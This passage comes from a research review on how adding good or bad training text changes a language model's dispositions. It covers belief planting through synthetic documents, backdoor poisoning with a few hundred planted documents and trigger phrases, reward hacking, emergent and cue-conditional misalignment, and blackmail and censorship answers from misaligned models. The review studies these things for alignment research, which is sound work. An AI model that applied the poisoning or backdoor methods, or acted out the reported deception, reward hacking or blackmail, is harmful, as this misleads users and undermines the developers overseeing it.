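| Delete 99% of the bad | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Add 9,900 good | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| Delete all of the bad | 0 | 100 | 0% |

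Increasing the share of bad documents deleted from 90% to 99% means finding another 81 of them, while getting the same improvement by addition takes another 9,000 good documents. Adding a finite number of good documents can never match deleting every bad one, because the bad documents would still make up some share of the total.

The formula for *a* does not include the number of bad documents, *b*, so the amount of new text needed to match a given percentage deletion depends on how much good text the corpus already has. If the corpus had 10 good documents instead of 100, only 90 new ones would match a 90% deletion. But neither edit would achieve much, since the deletion would leave 90 bad documents and 10 good ones, which is still a bad share of 90%. In this model, deletion works poorly when there is little good text.

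Under this model, deletion requires changing fewer documents than addition when a developer wants a low rate of bad behaviour. Starting from 900 bad documents and 100 good ones, the developer could reduce the bad share to 50% by deleting 800 bad documents or adding 800 good ones. Reducing it to 10% would take about 889 deletions or 8,000 additions.

### Testing the model on real training runs

The results of Tice and colleagues contradict this prediction. Under the share model, no amount of added text should reduce misalignment more than a filter that removes nearly every hostile portrayal of AI, which is what they intended their filter to do. But filtering lowered the misalignment rate only to 31%, while adding aligned documents lowered it to 9%.

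A defender of the share model could reply that the filter removed good text about AI too, leaving almost nothing to take a share of. The unfiltered versions of the model avoid this problem. Their misalignment rates were 45% with no added text and 9% with 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents. If these rates equal the bad shares, then, with amounts in billions of tokens:

b / (b + g) = 0.45 and b / (b + g + 5.5) = 0.09

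The solution is about 0.62 billion tokens of bad behaviour and 0.76 billion of good behaviour in the original corpus. With those amounts, adding 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned documents should have raised the rate from 45% to 89%, but it rose only to 51%. The fit is rough because guessing on two-option questions accounts for some of the 45%, but a 38-point error is too large for guessing to explain.

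The share model also leaves out timing. Tice and colleagues trained more versions with only 500 million tokens of aligned documents, about a tenth of the original amount, and added these documents late in training. One version received them during midtraining, mixed with 50 billion tokens of other text. Another received them after midtraining, in a short stage of continued pretraining on one billion tokens, half of which came from the aligned documents. The table shows the misalignment rates without a system prompt.

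| Stage with aligned documents | Amount | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15% | 13% |

With the amounts calculated above, the share model predicts 33% for both late versions before post-training. The actual rates were 6% and 0.9%, both lower than the rate with eleven times as much text spread throughout training. The pattern was the same for misaligned documents. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of them throughout training raised the rate to 51%, but adding half a billion raised it to 67% in midtraining and 74% in continued pretraining.

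The share model ignores the order of the corpus, but a real model trains on text in sequence, and each update to its parameters can partly undo earlier ones. Few updates follow the text near the end, so its effect is weakened less. The higher concentration of aligned documents may also have helped in continued pretraining. That stage had only about 240 updates, each using roughly two million tokens of aligned documents, compared with about 40,000 per update in the other stages.

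The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is a less convincing explanation for the stronger effect of the late documents. Developers usually lower it during a stage so that the model settles. Tice and colleagues lowered it from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, then raised it to 0.000225 at the start of midtraining and again at the start of continued pretraining. The model could therefore still change appreciably when the late documents arrived. But the average rate was lower in both late stages than in pretraining, so larger steps cannot be the main reason for the stronger effect.

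Post-training changed the ranking. The version with aligned text throughout became the best, at 13%, with the continued pretraining version close behind at 15%. Both scored 9% with a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The midtraining version lost far more of its advantage and ended with only about half the benefit of using aligned text throughout. Tice and colleagues ran each version once, so this could be chance, but that is less likely because midtraining also did worst after post-training when they repeated the comparison on the filtered corpus, at 20% against 16% for text throughout and 12% for continued pretraining. They have no clear explanation for why midtraining did worse.

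Even 500 million tokens may be more than a model of this size needs. The researchers tested their models every 2,000 updates during midtraining, with the first test after about 84 million tokens of added documents. Misalignment rates typically reached their final level fairly early in midtraining. But midtraining also taught the models the multiple-choice format, so part of the early change could come from learning how to answer.

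Late addition did less well in a small trial for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which tested whether 1.7-billion-parameter models chose answers that fitted a written set of values. Models trained with comments from the start chose the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 28% for models given comments only in midtraining and 26% for models given none. Starting late probably also meant fewer comments in total, so the trial does not separate timing from amount. Still, a developer has reason, from this trial and the midtraining result of Tice and colleagues, to test the effect of late addition after post-training before relying on it.

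### Number, variety and repetition

Much of the evidence on how many documents are needed comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which researchers often use to teach facts. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught models false claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They usually trained on 40,000 documents, but tried between 10,000 and 80,000. More documents strengthened belief in every model they tried, and so did training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents several times. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact for its standard models and trained on each document once.

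The documents can be similar in content. Wang and colleagues compared a million tokens of varied documents with a million tokens of paraphrases of one description of the false claim. The paraphrases did about as well in their strictest test, in which the model sees both the true and the false account and reasons about which is more likely. They concluded that consistency was crucial, since documents that contradicted the claim or left it out weakened the effect. The documents also don't need to look real. In *Believe It or Not*, a Llama model learned from text that it rated as machine-written.

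Instilling a disposition probably takes more added text than teaching a fact. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote a list of positive traits and trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a world in which Gemini has them. According to the team's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the first models trained this way were better at naming the traits in answer to abstract questions, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Text that is enough for recall may therefore be too little to change behaviour, or may be the wrong kind. The team spent many weeks without good results, and most of the changes it credits with the eventual improvement were to the quality and structure of the documents.

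Repetition is also riskier for teaching a disposition than for teaching a factual belief. A model loses little by learning a false law of gravity from near-identical texts, because the law applies everywhere, but a good habit usually applies only in some situations. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote example conversations in which Gemini did. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". More examples of the same kind would have made the problem worse because, as the team explains, a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" learns to always do Y.

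The team now checks for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of the data and lists recurring features, and software merges the lists. A grader then counts how often each feature appears in a larger sample. In one experiment, the team removed answers that opened by validating the user's feelings. The share of the trained model's answers with such an opening fell from 26% to 20%, while its score on a test of whether it confirms users' delusions hardly changed. Added text can therefore pass on a stylistic habit that a safety test would not detect.

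Few studies have measured how a disposition changes with the amount of text. *Bioalignment* (2026) measured this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that tended to favour synthetic technology over biological systems. The model started at −0.141 on the study's scale, where 0 is neutral and positive scores favour biology.

| Added text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.141 |
| 5.5 million tokens | −0.009 |
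| 11 million tokens | +0.041 |
| 16.5 million tokens | +0.029 |
| 22 million tokens | +0.032 |

The first 5.5 million tokens produced most of the gain, and adding more than 11 million brought no further improvement. After the score levelled off during training, it still fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.036, so the differences in score among the three largest amounts are weak evidence that one works better than another.

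More text brings larger gains in some experiments than in others. Baines and colleagues found that more text about their charter only slightly strengthened a model's tendency to follow it and its resistance to contradictory examples. But in Anthropic's work, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. A preference between two kinds of technology may be easier to shift than behavior in an unfamiliar and tempting situation.

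*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to correct problems such as hallucination and social bias, and reports how much training data 1,449 of these methods used. Methods for hallucination used about ten times as many examples as methods for social bias, so different problems seem to call for different amounts. But among methods for the same problem, those with more data did not generally score higher. For seven of the problems, the correlation between the amount of data and the score was between −0.12 and +0.11. This suggests that the agents improved their methods mainly in ways other than adding data. It does not show that adding data to a given method would be useless, because the methods also differed in other respects.

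### Compassion for animals

A study that compares kinds of text can easily end up comparing amounts of text. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents or example answers better teach a model concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training largely neglects. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, already an assistant, on about 2,500 documents and another copy on about 2,500 questions with compassionate answers.

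The documents were institutional reports and policy papers. A template combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas and 8 types of document, and repeated key phrases such as "welfare considerations". The researchers wanted the model to connect animal welfare with many subjects through the same few phrases. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something that competent organisations and AI systems practise routinely, and never told the reader to care about animals.

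The test had 26 questions on topics such as farming, wildlife management and research ethics. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on answers scored 40.4%. But the documents supplied 5.12 million training tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million from the answers. The documents were much longer, and the second model was trained only on the words of the answers, which averaged 74 tokens each. The result therefore shows that one training procedure beat another but, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge, not that training on documents is more effective per token.

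The advantage also proved short-lived. The researchers trained both copies further on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Unrelated examples | Documents first | Answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Strangely, the copy trained on answers improved with unrelated training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the format of the new examples contributed to this, so part of the score may reflect how well a model answers questions in general.

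The models of Tice and colleagues, by contrast, kept 22 of their 36 points through training on more than two million example conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training, since they added documents to a finished assistant, while Tice and colleagues added them to a base model. The amount of added text may also matter, because Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many tokens.

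Two further comparisons in the study concern the content of the added text. In one, the control model trained on documents about urban density, produced by a matching process. The animal-welfare model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, so the subject of the documents accounted for about 11 points. In the other, three language models wrote documents from the same template. Training on text by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. The choice of writer seems to have changed the score by 8 or 9 points, though each result comes from a single training run. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the test answers and may have favoured phrasing like its own.

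### A count or a share?

Tice and colleagues' aligned documents made up about 1% of a corpus of 550 billion tokens. To keep the same share, a developer training on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, would need 320 billion tokens of such documents. If the amount needed does not grow with the corpus, 5.5 billion tokens would be enough, which is less than 0.02% of the larger corpus. Tice and colleagues leave open whether the share or the amount has to stay the same.

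The best evidence that the amount needed is fixed comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learns this backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

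The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more clean text. The two smallest sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text and trained each combination three times. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked reliably at every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of planted text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

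Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

In another experiment, researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. But when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the number of separate updates matters. If so, concentration does less to explain why documents added late, through continued pretraining, are effective.

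Results from a narrow trigger may not carry over to a broad disposition, because no other text in the corpus contradicts the planted documents. The trigger phrase appears only in those documents, and gibberish follows it every time, so the share of trigger documents that lead to gibberish is 100% whether the corpus holds 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The share model, applied only to documents on the same matter, would therefore predict the same success at every size. The experiment shows that the share of the whole corpus is unimportant for a backdoor, but it doesn't test what happens when the corpus also contains contrary examples.

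Training text already contains stories about AI systems that conflict with the added ones. A web corpus ten times as large probably contains about ten times as many stories about rebellious machines, so a fixed number of good stories would make up a smaller part of the training text about AI. A disposition must also appear in many situations, including ones that no added document describes, while a backdoor only has to link one phrase to one response. Souly and colleagues say that future work should examine whether more complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the finding as one about simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

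Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The number of examples needed to create a behaviour may therefore be too small to preserve it during later training.

Existing experiments on dispositions do not show whether the effect depends on the number of added documents or on their share of the corpus. When researchers mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, but the total stayed at 10,000 answers, so the number of Gemini answers rose too. Separating the two would require adding the same documents to corpora of different sizes.

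*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed to bring risky dispositions down to a set target. Computation grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters. Since the computation for one example grows roughly in proportion to N, a model ten times as large must have needed only about 30% as many examples. The researchers treat the fitted line only as a summary of the sizes they tested, and they corrected models that had already finished pretraining. The result suggests that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples, but it does not show how much the contrary text in a larger corpus would offset this.

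The amount of text needed is a less pressing question when the text is added late in training, because the developer can then control how much other text is mixed with it. Half a billion tokens can make up half of a short final stage, however large the earlier corpus was. The earlier text may still matter, since a model trained on far more text about hostile machines could need a stronger correction.

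## Does added text replace the old disposition or only cover it?

A model that behaves well after training on good examples may have lost its old habit, or it may still have the habit and show it only under certain conditions. The habit is masked if it returns under pressure and overridden if it does not. The difference matters because developers and their customers routinely fine-tune finished models for new tasks. If that training brings back a masked habit, users could see behaviour that never appeared in the developer's tests.

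### Tests for an override

| Test | What the tester does | Sign of a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Argues with the model or tells it to doubt its training | The old answer returns |
| Unrelated training | Fine-tunes the model on harmless material, such as mathematics | The old behaviour returns |
| Retraining | Fine-tunes the model on examples of the old behaviour | The behaviour returns much faster than a new model would learn it |
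| Internal measurement | Examines the model's internal activity | The old behaviour has left a trace |

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses both kinds of further training. The researchers first suppress a model's misbehaviour with standard methods. They then either retrain the model on the data that caused the misbehaviour or fine-tune it on 6,000 worked examples of reasoning, and check how much of the misbehaviour comes back.

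Retraining a model on bad examples is evidence of a covered disposition only if the model relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it, because any model will learn bad behaviour from enough bad examples. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted. They then counted the training steps it needed on the original grammar before it used the deleted rules nearly as often as that grammar does. The network relearned the rules much faster than a network with random parameters learned them, except at the grammar's lowest level. This advantage disappeared after very long fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that at first only covers a disposition may therefore replace it if the developer trains for long enough.

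Measuring relapse after unrelated training also requires giving the original model the same training for comparison. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers trained Gemma and Llama models to rely less on cues in the prompt, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Depending on the training method, the Gemma models lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also made the original model follow cues more. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the Gemma models' relapse was too small to distinguish from chance.

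For internal measurements, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model that had memorised a secret. The researchers edited the model so that it no longer gave the secret away, but a probe still detected the secret perfectly. After one step of training on the secret, the model gave it away again.

All four tests together can still miss a habit that returns only when a prompt resembles the original bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this pattern in a model that looked well behaved on ordinary questions.

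### How deeply models hold false facts

The most thorough use of the challenge and internal tests concerns facts. *Believe It or Not* measures "belief depth", the extent to which a planted fact behaves like one that the model learned in pretraining. The researchers used three criteria:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or somebody argues against it.
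- Internal representation: the model's activity for the planted fact resembles its activity for true statements.

They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were about slightly earlier events. A third group contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group was "egregious" and included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

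The researchers compared three ways of planting a claim in a model. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters selected parameters to link a subject to a new object, for example by linking the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

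The tests of generality included tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and SDF models used the false baking temperature of 450°F in such tasks, while directly edited models mostly did not.

Prompting was much less robust than SDF. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked them to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. SDF models usually defended it, except when it was egregious. More reasoning made little difference, and a reasoning model trained with SDF changed its position in at most about 10% of its chains of reasoning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports an intermediate case, in which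 models were trained to accept whatever facts the prompt listed. Those models resisted challenges better than ordinary prompted models but abandoned the facts in longer arguments.

Models trained with SDF often dropped a false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model was about as easily swayed toward the false claim when the search results supported it. The result is therefore better evidence of how strongly models follow search results than of whether the old belief survived SDF.

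The egregious claims are the clearest case of added text only covering the old disposition. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model could still draw on the true law when it was prompted to doubt the false one.

The internal evidence depends on the probe. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the planted claims as true, whether they came from SDF or from a prompt. Since models abandon prompted claims under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of an override. A stricter test used probes trained specifically to distinguish 20 false facts from 20 true ones, all planted in an 8-billion-parameter model. These probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and three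 of the five SDF claims about earlier events.

A model may still believe planted claims even if a probe can separate them from true ones. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe partly detected this difference.

How deep the change went also depended on the variety of the documents. Using more kinds of document, while keeping the total at 40,000, hardly affected the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the indirect tests. A developer who asks only direct questions could therefore mistake a shallow change for a deep one.

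### Whether strong beliefs are harder to move

*Believe It or Not* found that false claims took hold better when the original model, made to choose between the false answer and the true one, assigned the false answer a higher probability. This probability was the best predictor of success, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility predicted success less accurately.

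A smaller probing experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. One researcher used SDF to plant three egregious claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then used a probe to estimate how probable each model found related statements. For example, a claim that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet would make it more likely that schools had updated their science lessons. Statements with starting probabilities near 0 or 1 moved further than those near the middle. Among statements that the planted claim made more likely, the rank correlation between starting probability and change averaged −0.67, so those with the lowest starting values tended to rise the most.

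Part of this pattern may come from the measurement. A probability near 0 has little room to fall, and training on the false claims also made the probe worse at separating ordinary truths from falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between its scores for the two shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. Training on mathematics also shrank the gap, to 0.75, so false text is not the only cause. However, unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, which suggests that the pattern is not entirely an artefact of the measurement.

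The two findings are compatible because one concerns how far a belief moves and the other where it ends up. In the larger model, the probe's estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the false baking instructions and from 0.40 to 0.94 for a claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. The belief in the baking instructions moved a long way but still ended at roughly even odds. A strong prior made the model's belief harder to replace fully, though it did not keep the belief in place.

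### The surface-layer objection

After Wang, Griffin and colleagues published their work on SDF in 2025, a critic objected that the planted beliefs would probably be brittle. The critic argued that a model could learn from synthetic text what to say without changing its underlying picture of the world, which may already include the fact that the documents sound artificial. They compared the model to a Soviet party member who repeats *Pravda* on the right occasions, and suggested that if it reflected on its planted beliefs, it might recognise many of them as lies.

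One of the method's developers replied that SDF does not train a chatbot to recite the claims. The model trains on text that looks like ordinary web pages and later asserts the claims in conversation, which the training did not include. When the researchers told a model about the technique and asked it for the truth, its answers still matched the planted claims, and it could not say which of its beliefs were synthetic. The developer agreed that only experiments could settle the question.

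The later experiments in *Believe It or Not* mostly support this reply. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about SDF before planting the false claims, and the claims took hold as well as they did without this training. They also compared SDF with instructions to pretend that a claim was true. The model told to pretend gave similar answers to simple questions, but when a false answer would cause real harm, it dropped subtle claims far more often than the SDF models did, so the SDF models were doing something other than pretending. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, held the planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

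Other results support the critic. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, SDF models often named the planted claim, so reflection can reveal it even if the model keeps asserting it. The critic also pointed out that developers have already trained some models to say misleading things about themselves, such as that they have no goals, and that users can sometimes lead these models to doubt such statements. Models that become better at examining their own reasoning may come to doubt them without a user's help.

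Another commenter proposed a harder test, in which researchers would plant 100 false facts in a model, train it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and see whether it could identify the other 50. The training would strongly push the model to use any knowledge it retained, so a failure would be better evidence that the original knowledge was gone. The commenter did not expect the 2025 models to pass. The strict probes in *Believe It or Not* test a model's internal activity in a similar way, and they detected most of the planted claims.

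*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that checking whether SDF has worked is much like checking what any other model believes. In both cases, the model may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context.

### From facts to dispositions

The experiments on belief depth covered isolated facts, and the researchers say they did not test beliefs about values. The results probably apply only partly to dispositions. Once a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, an ordinary baking question gives it little reason to answer differently, but a disposition such as honesty has to hold even when a task rewards dishonesty. After Google DeepMind's first attempts to give Gemini positive traits, for example, the models could name the traits but did not reliably display them.

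The finding about plausibility seems to carry over. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. They added midtraining documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to hack would not take this as a sign that it had a bad character.

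The documents led the models to describe reward hacking favourably and approve more of their own hacked answers. But the models still became strongly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to hack. Telling models during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can predictably steer later learning when it adds a new association, but has difficulty overriding an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad actor.

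This distinction matters when comparing adding with deleting. The unfiltered model of Tice and colleagues answered almost as if guessing, so it had no strong bad disposition to override. That may be partly why the aligned documents worked well. Anthropic's model had a stronger habit, blackmail, which the documents and stories reduced but did not eliminate.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that whatever a model learns from a small amount of late text will tend to wear off. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster it returns when later training pushes the other way.

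Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability *p*, a computer can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ *p* bits. Text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and text with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Training a model to predict its data is therefore the same as training it to compress that data.

Ji and colleagues then imagine one model of limited size compressing several datasets together. They picture the text as a branching tree, in which each branch has a weight equal to the frequency of that continuation. The model can store the tree only down to a certain depth. When it trains on several datasets, the weight of each branch is an average in which larger datasets count for more:

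p = (p₁|D₁| + p₂|D₂| + …) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + …)

Here |D₁| is the size of the first dataset and p₁ is the branch's weight in it. Let D₁ be the pretraining text, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller amount of new text. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both of the earlier datasets gets worse, but not at the same rate:

rate of loss on D₂ ≈ k × rate of loss on D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

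The relation holds only up to a constant factor. For Olmo 3, k is about 130 if all of its post-training text counts as alignment data. The researchers compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is the stiffer spring, which stretches less when the two are pulled.

The proof treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training. Order matters in practice, since aligned documents had a larger immediate effect when they came late in training. The result therefore can't be applied directly to real training to conclude that good examples added in post-training are fragile and that a developer would do better to put them in pretraining. In the proof, pretraining text also lasts longer only to the extent that there is more of it. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, only slightly more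 than their 4 billion tokens of example answers, so if the documents are counted as a separate dataset, the argument does not predict that they would last much longer.

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama models on each of three datasets and saving every model at three points. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower prediction error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This evidence is indirect, because the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

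To test for rebound, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. Their higher starting point could explain why these models got worse faster, but not why they ended up worse. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of one small model pretrained on more text (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

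These results suggest that a large early improvement may not last. But the later training data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the models did not revert on their own. The researchers also acknowledge that cost prevented them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, and that their proof assumes a particular statistical distribution of text. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples, proposing that those furthest from an aligned model's own predictions contribute most to reversion.

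Returning a model to its old behaviour may not erase the good examples either. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on positive film reviews, then trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour matched the original model's. It still gave the positive reviews a slightly higher probability than the original model did. In one run, the typical probability per token was 5.0% for the original model, 5.5% for a reversed model that had first trained on positive reviews for 128 steps, and 5.6% for one that had done so for 1,024 steps. Models with more of this initial training also relearned the good behaviour faster. A model can therefore keep traces of both dispositions, and its current behaviour shows only which one is stronger.

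### Further training on harmless text

Tice and colleagues tested their own models for elasticity. After post-training, they fine-tuned the main versions on another 728 million tokens, in about 1.9 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. None of this material was meant to change how the models behaved. The models' misalignment rates generally stayed where they had been after post-training. If post-training had only masked what the models learned earlier, the rates should have drifted back towards their levels before post-training.

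The version with misaligned text gives the most informative result. Post-training had lowered its rate by 24 points, so a full reversion would have been easy to see. The rate of the version with aligned text had risen by only 4 points, so a return to its earlier level would have been hard to detect. More importantly, that version did not drift up towards the unfiltered model's much higher rate. The aligned text therefore passed one test for an override, but the test was fairly gentle because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and nothing in the new data rewarded bad behaviour. Reinforcement learning that rewards success at a task is a harsher test, and the effect of added documents has sometimes faded under it.

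The researchers had first reported the opposite. In a preliminary account from December 2025, they fine-tuned an earlier set of models on about 120 million tokens of similar material. The unfiltered version and the one with misaligned text returned to their rates before post-training, while the filtered version and the one with aligned text stayed well behaved. This looked like strong evidence for elasticity, and that good pretraining text protects against it. When they repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, the pattern disappeared, and their revised paper reports no reversion. They concluded that they had read too much into the first result, although they could not explain why the trend had looked so clear. Since a modest change to the set-up reversed the conclusion, the new result also needs repeating on other models and data. The effects of added text do not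 always survive harmless training, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh found with their documents on animal welfare.

### Narrow harmful training

The aligned text gave no clear protection against training on bad examples. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main versions on three sets of subtly harmful answers to innocent questions. The sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and encouragement of dangerous sports. They then asked general questions and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

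All four versions showed emergent misalignment after training on each of the three sets. The rates differed, but no version did consistently better than the others. After training on financial advice, the version with aligned text recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The harmful training also substantially raised misalignment rates on the two-option questions, where the aligned documents had been most effective.

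This result shows that a good disposition from pretraining does not withstand new bad training. It does not show that the aligned text had only covered an old disposition, which then returned. If the misbehaviour had come from old stories about hostile machines, the filtered version should have resisted better, because its training text contained almost none of them, but it became misaligned as well. The models could have built a reckless or malicious character from many other sources, such as fictional villains or bad advice on the web, and the fine-tuning itself supplied new examples. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how many harmful examples each version needs before it becomes misaligned. If the aligned text had only covered an old disposition, the version with that text should become misaligned about as quickly as the unfiltered one, and the filtered version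 should take longer.

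## Can added good examples leave the bad behaviour in place for certain prompts?

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow subject also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice when nobody has mentioned code. Adding harmless examples to the training data can nearly eliminate this misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but the model may still misbehave when a question resembles the bad examples. In April 2026, *Conditional misalignment* named this pattern and showed that it can remain after several common remedies.

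### Mixing bad examples with harmless ones

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on bad and harmless examples combined in three ways. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", with and without a cue (a detail that recalls the bad examples).

In one experiment, all the training examples were recipes. The fish recipes contained something poisonous and the others were safe, so the cue was a mention of fish or the sea. In another, the researchers mixed insecure code with helpful conversations from a different source, and the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. They also trained models on the insecure code first and the conversations afterwards, and tested them with the same cue. The results for GPT-4o were:

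| Training data | Share of bad data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 20% | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three of the questions |
| Code and conversations, mixed | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Code and conversations, mixed | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Code, then 10,000 conversations | 100% in the first stage, 0% in the second | Near 0% | 0.41% |

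GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern with the mixed code and conversations, but at higher rates. With the cue, it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time when 20% of the data was insecure code and 43.3% of the time when 90% was. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment with the cue.

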